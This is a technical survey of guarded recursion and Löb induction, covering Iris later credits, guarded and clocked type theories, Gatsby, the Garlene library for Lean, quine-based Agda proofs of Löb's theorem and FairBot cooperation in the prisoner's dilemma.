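Even in proofs of safety, the usual ways of removing the ▷ from an invariant's content sometimes all fail. Suppose a thread opens an invariant that contains a second invariant, and its next step needs the memory cell inside the second. Invariants are not timeless, and the commuting rules have nothing to move the ▷ past. The program step would remove the ▷, but the thread needs the cell to take that step.

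Later credits solve this problem by letting a proof remove a ▷ at a different point from the program step that justifies it. Every program step produces one credit, written £1, which the proof can spend at any later point to turn some ▷P into P. A credit is a resource like ownership of a memory cell, so a proof can pass it to another function or put it in an invariant for other threads to use, but cannot copy it.

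*Later Credits*, by Spies and colleagues, illustrates the mechanism with the program ℓ ← f(41 + 1), which computes 42, applies f to it and writes the result to the cell ℓ. An invariant requires that ℓ always contain a natural number, and f is known to return one.

1. The program computes 41 + 1. This is a step, so the proof earns £1.
2. The program runs f. The specification of f does not mention the credit, so the proof still has it afterwards.
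3. For the write, the proof opens the invariant and receives ▷(ℓ contains a natural number).
4. The proof spends £1 and removes the ▷.
5. The program writes the result of f to ℓ, and the proof closes the invariant.

The content of this invariant is timeless, so the proof could also have removed the ▷ without using a program step. But lines 3 and 4 work the same way for an invariant that contains another invariant, where the older methods fail.

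Credits do not bring back the liar argument. The manual's full definition of A(γ) requires ¬P to be persistent, so that the proof can use it repeatedly. A proof could now refute A(γ) by consuming a credit, but that refutation would not be persistent, because a credit can be used only once.

Later credits also don't help prove termination, because a program that runs forever keeps gaining them, whereas the budget in Transfinite Iris is fixed at the start and shrinks as the proof removes ▷s. Later credits are useful because they allow more proofs and simpler ones. For example, Spies and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions a program can attach callbacks to a promise in any order without a visible difference. Earlier step-indexed methods could not handle this, because they removed ▷s only during the steps of one of the two programs being compared, and those steps could come too early.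 With later credits, the proof can save a credit from an early step and use it to remove a ▷ later.

Later credits can also make up for the commuting rules that Transfinite Iris lacks. Spending one credit on ▷∃x. Φ(x) gives ∃x. Φ(x), so there is no ▷ left to move past the quantifier. *Shaking Up the Foundations of Modern Separation Logic* (Spies, 2025) lists transfinite step-indexing among the extensions of later credits.

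### The state of these tools in 2026

Later credits are now a standard part of Iris. The Iris Project's *Iris 4.0 and std++ 1.8 released* presented them as the main new feature of the August 2022 version. Version 4.5, from March 2026, added support for them to two of the tactics users rely on to take steps and remove ▷s, according to the Iris Project's *Iris 4.5 and std++ 1.13 release*. Outside Iris, *PulseCore* (Ebner, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) includes them in a new logic for concurrent programs, alongside invariants that may contain any proposition.

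Support for ordinal indices has progressed more slowly. Transfinite Iris began as a separate version of Iris, and the main version has been adopting the idea in stages. The Iris Project's *Release of Iris 4.4 and std++ 1.12, Announcement of iris-contrib*, from June 2025, lists support for ordinal indices in resource algebras, the structures that define what a proof can own. The Lean version still has only natural-number indices, and de Medeiros and colleagues are looking for a concise, fast and robust way to implement ordinal ones. Iris has also had Hoare triples that guarantee termination since version 3.2, but the Iris Project's *Iris 3.2 and std++ 1.2.1* describes their support for invariants as very limited.

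Some researchers avoid the later modality (▷) altogether. VeriFast, a widely used verification tool, lets users attach proof-only code to a program and pass that code around like data without it. *VeriFast's separation logic* (ECOOP 2025) reports the first proof that this feature is sound, for a logic described in the paper's title as "higher-order(ish)".

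## Can Löb induction be built into a dependently typed proof assistant?

Iris is a logic defined inside Rocq or Lean, and its ▷ applies to propositions. Writing programs with lob and proving theorems about them in the same language requires a proof assistant whose own type theory includes the "later" modality. Such a theory is consistent, since the topos of trees gives all the rules a meaning, but type checking it is difficult.

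### What a type checker has to decide

Agda, Rocq and Lean are dependently typed, which means that types can contain programs. For example, Vec(n) could be the type of lists with exactly n entries. If a function takes a Vec(4) and is given a Vec(2 + 2), the type checker computes 2 + 2 to confirm that the types are the same. Expressions that the checker can tell are equal in this way, without a proof from the user, are definitionally equal. Other equalities are propositional, which means that the user has to prove them and cite the proof wherever one expression has to replace the other.

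A checker typically decides whether two expressions are definitionally equal by computing both until nothing is left to compute, then comparing the results. This works only if computation always stops. Rocq therefore unfolds a recursive function on numbers only when its argument is visibly 0 or a successor. The equation lob(f) = f(next(lob(f))) has no comparable restriction. Its right-hand side contains lob(f) again, so a checker that keeps replacing the left side with the right never finishes.

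*A stratified approach to Löb induction* (Gratzer and Birkedal, 2022) argues that no checker can succeed, even one that unfolds lob only when necessary.

### The no-go theorem

The setting is Martin-Löf type theory, the standard dependent type theory, extended with ▷, next, ⊛ and lob. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- **Unfolding.** For every f, lob(f) and f(next(lob(f))) are definitionally equal.
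- **Streams.** There is a type S with a definitional isomorphism S ≅ Nat × ▷S. A function cons builds a stream from a number and a delayed stream, another function takes it apart, and applying one after the other is definitionally the same as doing nothing.
- **Injectivity.** If M and N have no free variables, and next(M) and next(N) are definitionally equal, then so are M and N.

The assumption about streams is mild, because a theory with a universe (a type whose elements are types) can define S using lob. Gratzer and Birkedal note that every guarded type theory in the literature has injectivity, although it does not follow from any such familiar feature. An "always" operator is enough to guarantee it, because it lets one remove a ▷ from an expression without free variables. The proof also uses the ordinary rules that two pairs are definitionally equal exactly when their components are,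 and that next(g) ⊛ next(a) equals next(g(a)).

1. For a function f from numbers to numbers, let go_f = lob(λr. λn. cons(f(n), r ⊛ next(n + 1))), and let tabulate(f) = go_f(0). By unfolding, go_f(n) equals cons(f(n), next(go_f(n + 1))). So tabulate(f) is the stream f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, with f(n) under n delays.
2. Suppose tabulate(f) and tabulate(g) are definitionally equal. Taking both streams apart shows that f(0) equals g(0) and that next(go_f(1)) equals next(go_g(1)). Injectivity removes the next, and the same argument applies to what remains. So f(n) equals g(n) for every n.
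3. Conversely, if f(n) equals g(n) for every n, the two streams agree at every position, and Gratzer and Birkedal conclude that they are definitionally equal.
4. An algorithm for definitional equality would therefore decide whether two functions on the natural numbers agree everywhere.

No algorithm can decide whether two functions agree on every input. Let f(n) be 1 if a given program has halted within n steps and 0 otherwise, and let g(n) always be 0. These functions agree everywhere exactly when the program never halts, so such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. If functions that agree everywhere count as definitionally equal, type checking is undecidable too, because a checker accepts "by reflexivity" as a proof that two expressions are equal exactly when they are definitionally equal.

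Step 3 is true in the topos of trees, where a stream is determined by its elements, but it fails for definitional equality in a type theory. A definitional equality has a finite derivation, which a computer can find by searching. If step 3 held, such a search could confirm that a program never halts for every program that doesn't, which is impossible.

The conclusion still holds if we choose the streams differently. Let p be a program that might return 0, return 1 or run forever. We use lob to define a single function that takes the state of a machine and returns the stream of its outputs, and apply it to two starting states. Both machines run p and output 0 while it runs. If p returns 0, both move to the same state z, which outputs 0 forever. If p returns 1, one machine moves to z and the other to a state that outputs 1.

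When p returns 0, finitely many unfoldings turn both streams into the same expression, so they are definitionally equal. When p returns 1, the argument of step 2 shows that they are not. Suppose some checker always answers correctly. We can write p to run this checker on p's own two streams and return 1 if the answer is "equal" and 0 if it is "not equal", so the checker is wrong whichever answer it gives.

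### One theory for checking, another for running

Gratzer (2025), in *A Modal Deconstruction of Löb Induction*, lists four things that an ideal guarded type theory would have:

- ▷ together with related modalities such as "always"
- lob, with at least a propositional equality for its unfolding
- canonicity, meaning that every closed program of type Nat computes to a numeral
- decidable type checking

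Researchers used to hope for definitional unfolding, and the no-go theorem led them to settle for the propositional version.

Gratzer and Birkedal's own response, GuTT, consists of two theories. In the static one, sGuTT, lob is a constant that never computes. Another constant, unfold, serves as a proof that lob(f) equals f(next(lob(f))), which users cite when they need the equation. The rest of sGuTT is an instance of MTT, a general framework for type theories with modalities. Gratzer had already proved that type checking is decidable in MTT. Adding two constants is like working under two extra assumptions, so type checking is decidable in sGuTT too.

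The drawback is that programs get stuck. In sGuTT, lob also defines the type of guarded streams, so even taking the head of a stream involves unfold. A program that should return 1 can end up as an expression containing constants that do not compute.

The dynamic theory, dGuTT, adds the missing definitional equalities. Its type checking is undecidable, but its programs run. Every program that type-checks in sGuTT has the same type in dGuTT, so users can check a program in sGuTT and run it in dGuTT.

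Running a program that produces an infinite stream requires a limit. Gratzer and Birkedal prove a guarded canonicity theorem in which a supply of fuel sets this limit. Evaluating a closed program of type ▷ⁿNat starts with n + 1 units of fuel. Going under each ▷ uses one unit, and the last unit is enough to obtain a numeral. Once the fuel is gone, the theory treats all expressions as equal, so evaluation never has to compute an infinite result. Fuel limits how many ▷s evaluation can go under, not how many steps it can take.

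Gratzer and Birkedal tested whether sGuTT is practical by using it to model synchronous programming, the style of languages such as Lustre. Programs in this style process streams that produce values only at certain times. The type of such a stream depends on another stream, of booleans, that records when values are present. One example program generates the stream of natural numbers. In dGuTT, computation shows that the stream's second element is 1, but proving this in sGuTT is awkward. Gratzer and Birkedal conjecture that every closed number in sGuTT is at least provably equal to a numeral.

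*Constructing (Co)inductive Types via Large Sizes* (2026) makes a similar compromise for a fixed-point operator that controls recursion with sizes instead of ▷. The operator unfolds definitionally in the model, but the type theory includes the unfolding only as a propositional equality, to keep type checking decidable. This equation still describes the operator completely, since any other solution is provably equal to it.

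### Clocks and ticks

In 2017, Patrick Bahr, Hans Bugge Grathwohl and Rasmus Møgelberg introduced Clocked Type Theory, a single theory that restricts when lob can unfold. Each ▷ belongs to a clock κ, as in Atkey and McBride's work. An element of ▷^κ A resembles a function that takes a tick as its argument, where a tick is evidence that time has passed on κ. Most ticks are variables, but the tick constant ⋄ runs a delayed computation immediately.

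If d is the delayed fixed point of f, d applied to ⋄ unfolds once, to f(d), while d applied to a tick variable does not unfold. According to *The clocks they are adjunctions* (2018), unrestricted use of ⋄ would make recursion unproductive. The basic rule therefore allows ⋄ only where no assumption mentions κ, and the same condition applies to the operation force for clocks.

The no-go theorem does not apply under these restrictions. Gratzer and Birkedal point out that only the outermost lob in tabulate(f) would unfold. The remaining recursive call is applied to a tick variable, so the checker does not unfold it. Bahr and his colleagues proved that computation in their theory always stops.

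The drawback is that lob rarely unfolds where users need it, because most reasoning takes place under assumptions that mention κ. Proving the unfolding equation under such assumptions requires tick irrelevance, the principle that a delayed value does not depend on which tick releases it. The 2017 theory lacks this principle, and adding it as an axiom would create expressions that do not compute.

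*Greatest HITs* (Kristensen, Møgelberg and Vezzosi, 2021) presents Clocked Cubical Type Theory, which makes tick irrelevance compute. It builds on cubical type theory, in which a proof that two things are equal is a path between them and programs can compute with paths. The new theory adds a path between any two ticks and rules for computing with it. It can also define types that are usually hard to handle in proof assistants, such as the type of systems in which each state has finitely many possible successors in no particular order. The paper justifies the rules with a mathematical model, but canonicity and decidable type checking are still conjectures.

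On paper, an extensional type theory avoids the problem, because it makes any two provably equal expressions definitionally equal. *Ticking clocks as dependent right adjoints* (2020) notes that the unfolding of a fixed point at ⋄ then becomes definitional. *Multi-clocked Guarded Recursion Beyond ω* (2025) also presents Clocked Type Theory with extensional equality. But type checking in such a theory can require finding an arbitrary proof, which no algorithm can always do.

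### Gatsby: Löb induction as a theorem

The theories so far all take lob as a primitive. Gratzer's 2025 paper instead derives it in a new theory called Gatsby (guarded accessible type theory).

The paper begins with another impossibility result. In MTT, the designer of a theory can choose any collection of modalities and any laws about how they combine. Gratzer proves that no choice is enough to yield Löb induction. Suppose that for some modality ○ we could derive

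(○⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥.

All the rules of MTT remain valid if we interpret every modality as doing nothing, so that ▷A is just A. Löb induction for ⊥, (▷⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥, then becomes (⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥, and applying it to the identity function gives ⊥. Since MTT is consistent, its rules alone cannot derive Löb induction, and any principle added to derive it must be false when ▷ does nothing.

Gatsby has a rule of this kind. Its modality ⊤ turns every type into a type with exactly one element. The laws that connect ⊤ to the other modalities imply that ▷A has exactly one element at the first stage, as in the topos of trees.

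The next ingredient is the proposition ∃n. ▷ⁿ⊥, which Gratzer calls acc. This is the proposition E that Löb induction proves in Iris even though no particular n works. Gratzer goes in the opposite direction and derives lob from acc. Given f : ▷A → A and a number n for which ▷ⁿ⊥ holds, we can construct a fixed point of f by ordinary induction on n:

- If n is 0, the hypothesis is ⊥, and anything follows.
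- If n is m + 1, then ▷ᵐ⊥ holds one step from now. By the induction hypothesis, a fixed point is available at that time, and applying f to it gives one that is available now.

A proof in Gatsby may use the n from acc only if every n would give the same result. Gratzer meets this condition by showing that f has exactly one fixed point.

Gatsby cannot prove acc. Gratzer notes that if it could, the no-go theorem would make its type checking undecidable. But for each n, Gatsby can prove that acc holds at stage n. A user can thus write a program of type acc → ▷ⁿNat, move it to stage n, supply the proof of acc available there, and get an ordinary number. As in dGuTT, n acts as fuel, but in Gatsby the user can write and run the program in a single theory.

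Users seldom have to mention acc. Gratzer calls a type A accessible if A is equivalent to acc → A, which means that one can assume acc when constructing an element of A. Numbers, booleans and guarded streams are all accessible, and most ways of building types preserve accessibility. The idea may also be useful outside type theory. Amin Timany has proposed adding acc to Iris as an axiom, as an equivalent but more intuitive formulation of Löb induction.

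Gratzer proves that Gatsby is consistent and that it can encode any program from a standard guarded type theory with propositional unfolding. He also uses Gatsby to prove type safety for a language with mutable references. Birkedal and colleagues had to finish the corresponding proof outside their theory, but Gatsby's modalities can remove the accumulated ▷s inside the theory.

Canonicity and decidable type checking are conjectures for Gatsby, which combines MTT with cubical type theory. Each of these theories has both properties, but nobody has proved them for the combination, even without the new rule. As evidence that the rule is harmless, Gratzer sketches a proof that, in MTT without the cubical part, a computer can decide where the rule applies.

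| Theory | Unfolding of lob | Decidable type checking | Canonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| dGuTT | definitional | no, proved | proved, with fuel |
| sGuTT | propositional | proved | no |
| Clocked Type Theory (2017) | definitional at ⋄, otherwise not provable | proved | proved |
| Clocked Cubical Type Theory | definitional at ⋄, otherwise propositional | conjectured | conjectured |
| Gatsby | propositional, given acc | conjectured | conjectured |

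### Guarded recursion in Agda

Philipp Stassen, Gratzer and Birkedal built a prototype proof assistant that implements sGuTT. Researchers have done more with Guarded Cubical Agda, an extension of Agda whose type checker has built-in rules for clocks and ticks. Kristensen and colleagues extended it with most of the new constructions of Clocked Cubical Type Theory.

An earlier formulation of clocked type theory in Agda had lob as an axiom that did not compute even at ⋄. Researchers still used it to formalize substantial results, including some about the π-calculus, a model of communicating processes. Gratzer and Birkedal take this as evidence that propositional unfolding is good enough in practice.

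According to *Garlene*, Guarded Cubical Agda is in effect a separate proof assistant that nobody maintains any more. It still has users. *Logical Relations on Display* (Schaefer, He and New, 2026) presents a library of about 35,000 lines for proving properties of programming languages. Almost all of it stays within Agda's safe subset, but one alternative version of a step-indexed proof depends on the guarded extension.

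### Garlene

Garlene, released in September 2026 by Sergei Stepanenko, Patrick Bahr and Rasmus Møgelberg, brings guarded recursion to Lean without changing Lean's type checker. It is a deep embedding, meaning its programs are syntax trees stored as Lean data, with their own typing rules. Iris, by contrast, defines its propositions directly as objects in a mathematical model. Garlene has a small programming language with ▷ and lob (written `fix`), a logic for reasoning about programs in that language, and a model in the topos of trees, which is used to prove the logic sound.

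The programming language has simple types, which cannot contain programs. Its type checker therefore never has to decide whether two programs are equal, and the no-go theorem does not apply. The logic can safely include the unfolding of `fix` as an equation, because Garlene uses the equation only inside proofs and only when the user requests it with the `gfix` tactic. The automatic simplifier does not unfold fixed points.

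Proofs look much like ordinary Lean proofs. The tactic `glöb` is the counterpart of Iris's `iLöb`. One of the paper's examples concerns computations that may take any number of steps, or never finish:

Delay A ≅ A + ▷(Delay A)

An element of Delay A is either a value of type A or a computation that continues one step later. The function map applies a given function to the eventual result. To prove that mapping the identity function changes nothing, one proceeds as follows:

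1. `glöb` adds the hypothesis that one step later, map(id, d) = d for every d.
2. Unfolding map gives two cases. If d is already a value, both sides are that value.
3. If d is a delayed computation w, the goal is to show that the delayed result of the recursive call equals w.
4. Two delayed values are equal if the values they deliver one step later are equal. The tactic `gmono` moves the proof to that later step and removes the ▷ from the hypothesis, which then proves the goal.

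The first of the paper's two case studies extends this example. It shows that Delay satisfies the monad laws, the standard equations for chaining computations. It also shows that for any type B with a function ▷B → B, each function from A to B extends in exactly one way to a function from Delay A to B that respects delays. The uniqueness proof again uses Löb induction.

The second case study gives a mathematical meaning to a small functional language with recursion. Programs denote elements of the type

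Dom ≅ Nat + 1 + ▷Dom + ▷(Dom → Dom),

whose four parts represent numbers, an error, delayed computations and delayed functions. Dom has a negative occurrence in its own definition, but under a ▷. Each step of execution corresponds to one delay in the program's meaning. The main theorem concerns closed, well-typed programs of type unit, a type with only one value. If the meaning of such a program reaches a result after k delays, the program really does run to that value. Garlene exports this as an ordinary Lean theorem. Neither case study contains new mathematics, but they show that the tool can handle complete developments.

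Because Garlene is simply typed, it cannot express a list type that specifies the list's length, or the streams in Gratzer and Birkedal's study of synchronous programming, whose types depend on other streams. Garlene also needs separate mechanisms for programs, proofs and recursive types, whereas in a dependent theory one `lob` covers all three. Its command for declaring recursive types accepts only certain forms. It has no inductive types, so the syntax of the small functional language had to be defined in Lean. It has only one clock, and therefore no direct way to turn guarded streams into ordinary ones. Stepanenko and his colleagues plan to explore adding more clocks and ordinal step indices, and letting users define recursive types with `fix` itself.

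## How can Löb's theorem be proved with a program that quotes itself?

In Garlene, Gatsby and the clocked type theories, ▷A is a statement about time, so proving Löb's theorem itself in a proof assistant requires a different type, □A, whose elements are proofs of A. It also requires a sentence that refers to its own proofs. In *Löb's Theorem*, Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein construct both in Agda. Their □A is a type of syntax trees, and their self-referential sentence comes from a quine, a program that outputs its own source code. Gross notes in *lob*, the project's code repository, that work on the quine began in June 2015 at a decision theory workshop run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety.

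### From a quine to the Löb sentence

A Python program can print its own source code by opening its own file. Without that shortcut, it needs a template:

```
T = 'T = %s\nprint(T %% repr(T))'
print(T % repr(T))
```

The text T contains the whole program except for T itself, and `%s` marks the gap where T should go. `repr(T)` is T with quotation marks around it. `T % repr(T)` puts this quoted copy into the gap and turns `%%` into `%`, which gives exactly the two lines above.

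To get from here to logic, Gross and colleagues imagine that Python had two more functions. □ takes the source code of a type and returns the type of syntax trees for programs of that type. Π takes two types and returns the type of functions from one to the other. For any type X, we can then write:

```
T = '(lambda T: Π(□(T %% repr(T)), X))(%s)'
φ = Π(□(T % repr(T)), X)
```

The text `T % repr(T)` is source code for φ, so φ is the type □φ → X. In words, φ is "if this sentence is provable, then X", which is the sentence H from Löb's proof. If X is ⊥, φ is Gödel's sentence. If we leave out Π and X, the same construction gives Henkin's sentence.

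We could also try to write the sentence from Curry's paradox, "if this sentence is true, then X", as a program by replacing □ with a function Eval that runs source code and returns its value. To compute φ, Python would have to run the source code of φ, which starts with the same call to Eval, so it would never finish. A program can safely contain its own source code as long as it does not have to run that code to find out what the code means.

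### Löb's theorem as a constructor

Python has no such □, so Gross and colleagues define small typed languages inside Agda, whose types and programs are Agda data. Term A is the Agda type of syntax trees for programs of type A, and □A is the corresponding type within the small language. An element of Term A stands for the fact ⊢ A.

Their simplest language has function types, box types and a single way to build a term:

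Löb : Term(□A → A) → Term A

This assumes the theorem outright. What Agda checks is that the assumption is consistent. The check is an interpretation, which turns types of the small language into Agda types and terms into Agda values. A → B becomes an Agda function type, and □A becomes Term A. For a term Löb(f), the value of f is a function that needs a syntax tree of type A, and Löb(f) is such a tree. So we can set

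value of Löb(f) = (value of f)(Löb(f)).

Agda accepts this as a terminating definition because the right-hand side interprets only f, which is smaller than Löb(f), and passes Löb(f) along as data. The whole development takes twelve lines.

The twelve-line proof is useful because its interpretation of Löb(f) does not depend on what other constructors the language has. Gross and colleagues call such an interpretation local. If every rule of a type theory has a local interpretation, adding the Löb constructor leaves the theory consistent. The proof does not show that every language satisfies Löb's theorem, and the language it uses contains no complete programs, since its only constructor needs an existing term to start from.

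They illustrate this by adding ⊥ and a type ⊤ with one element. The language then has a program of type ⊤. It has no program of type ⊥, because the interpretation would turn one into an element of Agda's own empty type. It also has no program of type □⊥ → ⊥, because Löb's theorem would turn one into a program of type ⊥. This last fact is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for the small language. Agda proves that the small language is consistent and that it cannot prove its own consistency.

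### Deriving the theorem from a quine

In a longer formalization of about a hundred lines, Gross and colleagues drop the Löb constructor and assume a type-level quine instead. For any type φ(v) with a gap v for the syntax tree of a type, the language has a type Quine(φ) and programs that convert in both directions between Quine(φ) and φ(⌜Quine(φ)⌝), where ⌜A⌝ is the syntax tree of A. This is the typed counterpart of the Python program that opens its own file, because self-reference is built in.

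The language also has three operations on syntax trees. We can quote any finished program, apply a quoted function to a quoted argument, and turn a syntax tree into a syntax tree for that syntax tree. These correspond, in order, to the three derivability conditions, and Quine takes the place of the diagonal lemma. The formalization therefore assumes the usual premises of Löb's proof and derives the theorem from them.

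Given a program f of type □A → A, let H be the quine for "□v → A". Call the two conversions

open : H → (□H → A)

close : (□H → A) → H

With names simplified, the proof is a program of three lines:

step(r) = apply(apply(⌜open⌝, r), quote(r))

h = close(λr. f(step(r)))

result = open(h)(⌜h⌝)

Here r is source code for a program of type H. The function step, of type □H → □A, returns the source code of a second program without running it. That second program opens the one r encodes and applies it to its own source code. Applying f to the output of step gives an A, so λr. f(step(r)) has type □H → A, and h has type H. The last line opens h and applies it to its own source code, which gives an A.

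We can compute what f receives in the end. Opening h undoes the closing, so the result is f(step(⌜h⌝)). But step(⌜h⌝) is the source code for "open h and apply it to ⌜h⌝", which is the program called result. Hence

result = f(⌜result⌝).

The function f needs source code for an A to produce an A. The proof gives f the source code of the computation in which f is running.

The soundness check works as it did for the constructor. To interpret Quine(φ), we interpret φ with the syntax tree Quine(φ) in the gap, and we interpret open and close as identity functions. We don't interpret the tree itself, so the definition isn't circular.

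### Giving the quine a type

Assuming Quine leaves out the template T, which is the clever part of the Python program. Gross and colleagues also carried out the construction with a template, assuming only a function that adds a level of quotation, like Python's `repr`. The difficulty is finding a type for T.

T is source code for a type with a gap in it, and a quoted copy of T goes into the gap. So the gap must accept source code for a type with a gap that accepts source code for a type with a gap, and so on forever. If Code(τ) is the type of source code with a gap of type τ, then the gap in T must have a type τ such that τ = Code(τ), and no finite type expression satisfies this. Python avoids the problem because all strings have the same type, whatever they contain. Gödel numbering avoids it in the same way, because every code is a number. In the usual proof of Löb's theorem, the check that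 a number codes a well-formed formula comes only later.

Agda allows a solution that keeps the types. We can pair a piece of source code with a description of its gap, using a Σ type (a type of pairs in which the first component determines the type of the second). All these pairs have the same type P, even though the code in them can have gaps of different types. The gap in T can therefore have type P, which is a finite expression.

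Before using a package, the program has to open it and check whether the description is "a gap of type P". If it is, the program uses the code inside. Otherwise, it returns an arbitrary dummy type. The only package that reaches this point contains T, so the check always succeeds and the choice of dummy does not matter.

The language needs function types, pairs, syntax trees for all its own constructs, a test for whether two descriptions of gaps are equal, and the quotation function. Gross and colleagues conclude that Löb's theorem holds in any formalization of dependent type theory with these ingredients. Their article only outlines the proof, because the full code, which they supply separately, is long and mostly about substitution. The quotation function and the type of syntax trees are still assumptions. To remove them, one wouldha​ve to define syntax trees as an ordinary data type within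 the language and write `repr` as an ordinary recursive function on them. Gross and colleagues leave this for future work.

### Why such a language cannot interpret itself

A self-interpreter for one of these languages would need a program of type □A → A for every type A, including ⊥. But by Löb's theorem, a program of type □⊥ → ⊥ would give one of type ⊥. The same is true for any total language (one in which every program halts) where the theorem holds.

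F-omega, a typed lambda calculus in which programs can take types as arguments and every program halts, looks like a counterexample. Brown and Palsberg (2016) wrote a self-interpreter for it in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, which was a surprise because people commonly believed this was impossible. Ding and Zhang, in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, trace that belief to a theorem of computability theory that no total computable function can run all total computable functions. To see why, suppose u(n) runs program number n, and define g(n) = u(n)(n) + 1. If g is program number k, then g(k) = u(k)(k) + 1 = g(k) + 1, which no number satisfies.

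That argument gives every program a number as its code, so all codes have the same type. In F-omega, the type of a code depends on the type of the program. Érdi (2015) explains in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, a set of slides on Brown and Palsberg's result, that quotation turns a program of type τ into data of type Exp(τ), and that the interpreter has type Exp(τ) → τ. To define g here, we would have to take a code x, run it, and apply the result to x. If x has type Exp(σ), then σ has to be the type Exp(σ) → Nat, which is another infinite type, and F-omega doesn't have it. Brown and Palsberg also say that type checking excludes the diagonal step of the classical proof.

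Löb's proof needs a type of the same form, since H is equivalent to □H → A. Gross and colleagues discussed the case with Brown and found that the F-omega interpreter has no separate syntax for types and indexes its codes directly by the types of the surrounding language. There are two ways to write a Löb constructor in that setting. In one, the definition of □ refers to itself in a position that proof assistants forbid as potentially circular. The other has the type □(A → A) → □A, and interpreting it would require the general fixed-point operator, which is inconsistent. Codes of this kind do not validate Löb's theorem, so the corollary does not apply to them.

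A total language can contain what looks like a proof of its own soundness, and Andrej Bauer's *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016) helps explain how. It shows that Brown and Palsberg's definition admits a self-interpreter for practically any total language that can encode numbers and pairs, including System T, which is much weaker than F-omega. Bauer's codes are in effect pairs of a number and the program's value, and the interpreter returns the value. □A is then just A with a number attached, so a program of type □A → A is trivial to write and is no evidence that proofs are reliable. Bauer calls his construction an abuse of the definition and grants that Brown and Palsberg's interpreter has good structural properties that his lacks. But his example shows that we need to know what □ is before we can conclude much from having a program of type □A → A for every A.

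### Recursion on source code

The equation result = f(⌜result⌝) is an instance of a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. Kavvos sets it beside the more familiar kind of recursion:

First recursion theorem: for every f there is a u with u = f(u).

Second recursion theorem: for every f there is a u with u = f(⌜u⌝).

In the first theorem, f has type A → A and can use only the value of u. In the second, f has type □A → A and receives the source code of u, so the theorem's type is Löb's rule. Kavvos calls this recursion intensional because it depends on how a program is written, not only on the values it computes. With an interpreter, the second theorem implies the first, since f can run the code it receives. It is much less clear whether the first implies the second.

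The closeness of the two theorems explains why Krishnaswami found the Y combinator in Löb's proof. Without its quotation, the three-line program becomes

h = close(λr. f(open(r)(r)))

result = open(h)(h),

which is Curry's combinator with two type conversions added.

Kavvos built a programming language around intensional recursion. An expression "fix z in box M" has type □A if M has type A and may use z, of type □A, as its own source code. It computes by one rule:

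fix z in box M ⟶ box M[fix z in box M / z]

The notation on the right means that the whole expression replaces z inside M. One of Kavvos's examples is a computer virus. Suppose infect is a program that takes a virus's code and a file, and returns the file either unchanged or infected with that code. Then "fix z in box (infect z)" is the virus, and running it calls infect with the virus's own source code.

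Access to source code also lets a program compute functions it otherwise could not. A program in an ordinary functional language cannot compute an "x or y" that returns true whenever either argument is true, because it has to evaluate one argument first, and that one may never finish. With the source code of both arguments, the program can run them alternately, a few steps at a time, and stop as soon as one returns true.

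The language also includes an interpreter, so every type has a program. Kavvos accepts this, as designers of ordinary programming languages do. He proves that the result of a computation does not depend on the order of the steps, so the language's equations do not make all programs equal. In his thesis, *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017), he returned to Löb's original form of the rule because his earlier version was stronger.

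A well-known Haskell function named after Löb is further from the theorem than its type suggests. Piponi (2006), in *From Löb's Theorem to Spreadsheet Evaluation*, read □ as an arbitrary container, such as a list, and looked for a program of type □(□A → A) → □A. He found

loeb(x) = map(λg. g(loeb(x)), x).

The input to loeb is a container of functions, each of which computes one entry of the output from the whole output, as in a spreadsheet. If the input is a list of two functions, where the first returns the length of the output and the second returns a copy of its first entry, loeb returns 2 and 2.

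Piponi disclaimed any deep connection with the theorem, and Foner (2015), in *Functional Pearl*, explains what is missing. The function passed to map uses loeb(x), a value from outside the container. This requires a principle called functorial strength, which provability lacks. In logical terms, map would have the type (A → B) → (□A → □B). Taking A to be ⊤, which is always provable, turns this into B → □B, the completeness principle. loeb also calls itself, with no quine to justify the recursion. If the container is trivial, holding a single value, loeb is the Y combinator. Foner proposes a closed semi-comonad as a closer match for the provability box.

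### FairBot cooperates with itself

So far Löb's theorem has mostly ruled things out, but it can also help agents that reason about each other's proofs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects choose separately whether to stay silent or betray the other. If both stay silent, each spends one year in prison. If both betray, each spends two. If only one betrays, the betrayer goes free and the other spends three. Whatever the other does, each suspect does better by betraying, yet both would prefer mutual silence to mutual betrayal.

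In 2014, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, each copy's cooperation depends on a proof that the other cooperates, and it isn't obvious that either will find one.

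Löb's theorem settles the question. Let A be "the first bot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second bot cooperates with the first". From the definition of FairBot we have ⊢ □B → A and ⊢ □A → B. Gross and colleagues' Agda proof then goes as follows:

1. ⊢ □(□A → B), by quoting the proof of □A → B.
2. ⊢ □□A → □B, by distributing the box.
3. ⊢ □A → □□A, by the third derivability condition.
4. ⊢ □A → A, by chaining line 3, line 2 and □B → A.
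5. ⊢ A, by Löb's theorem.

Swapping A and B in the proof gives ⊢ B, so both bots cooperate. The proof uses only the two implications, so it also applies to two FairBots written differently.

Gross and colleagues use two formalizations. The first defines a general type of bots. Each bot takes its own source code and its opponent's, and returns a proposition that states whether it cooperates. This type refers to itself, so they build it with Quine. They leave the proof of self-cooperation in this version as an exercise. The proof above uses a simpler language, which can express facts about particular bots but not the general type. A program that plays the game would also have to search for proofs, which neither version does.

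The first derivability condition turns a finished proof of A into a proof of □A. In the simpler language, a programmer might mistakenly extend it to proofs that still depend on assumptions. Assuming A gives a proof of A from that assumption, so the extended condition would give □A, and discharging the assumption would give A → □A. Gross and colleagues prevent this by attaching a list of assumptions to the box. Quoting a proof of A that depends on A then gives only the harmless statement "A is provable from A".

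The soundness check shows why the small language cannot include A → □A. Under the interpretation, this principle would have to turn any Agda value of type A into a syntax tree of type A. Agda has a value of type ¬□⊥ because it proves the small language consistent. The principle would turn this value into a program of type ¬□⊥ in the small language, and Löb's theorem would turn that program into one of type ⊥.

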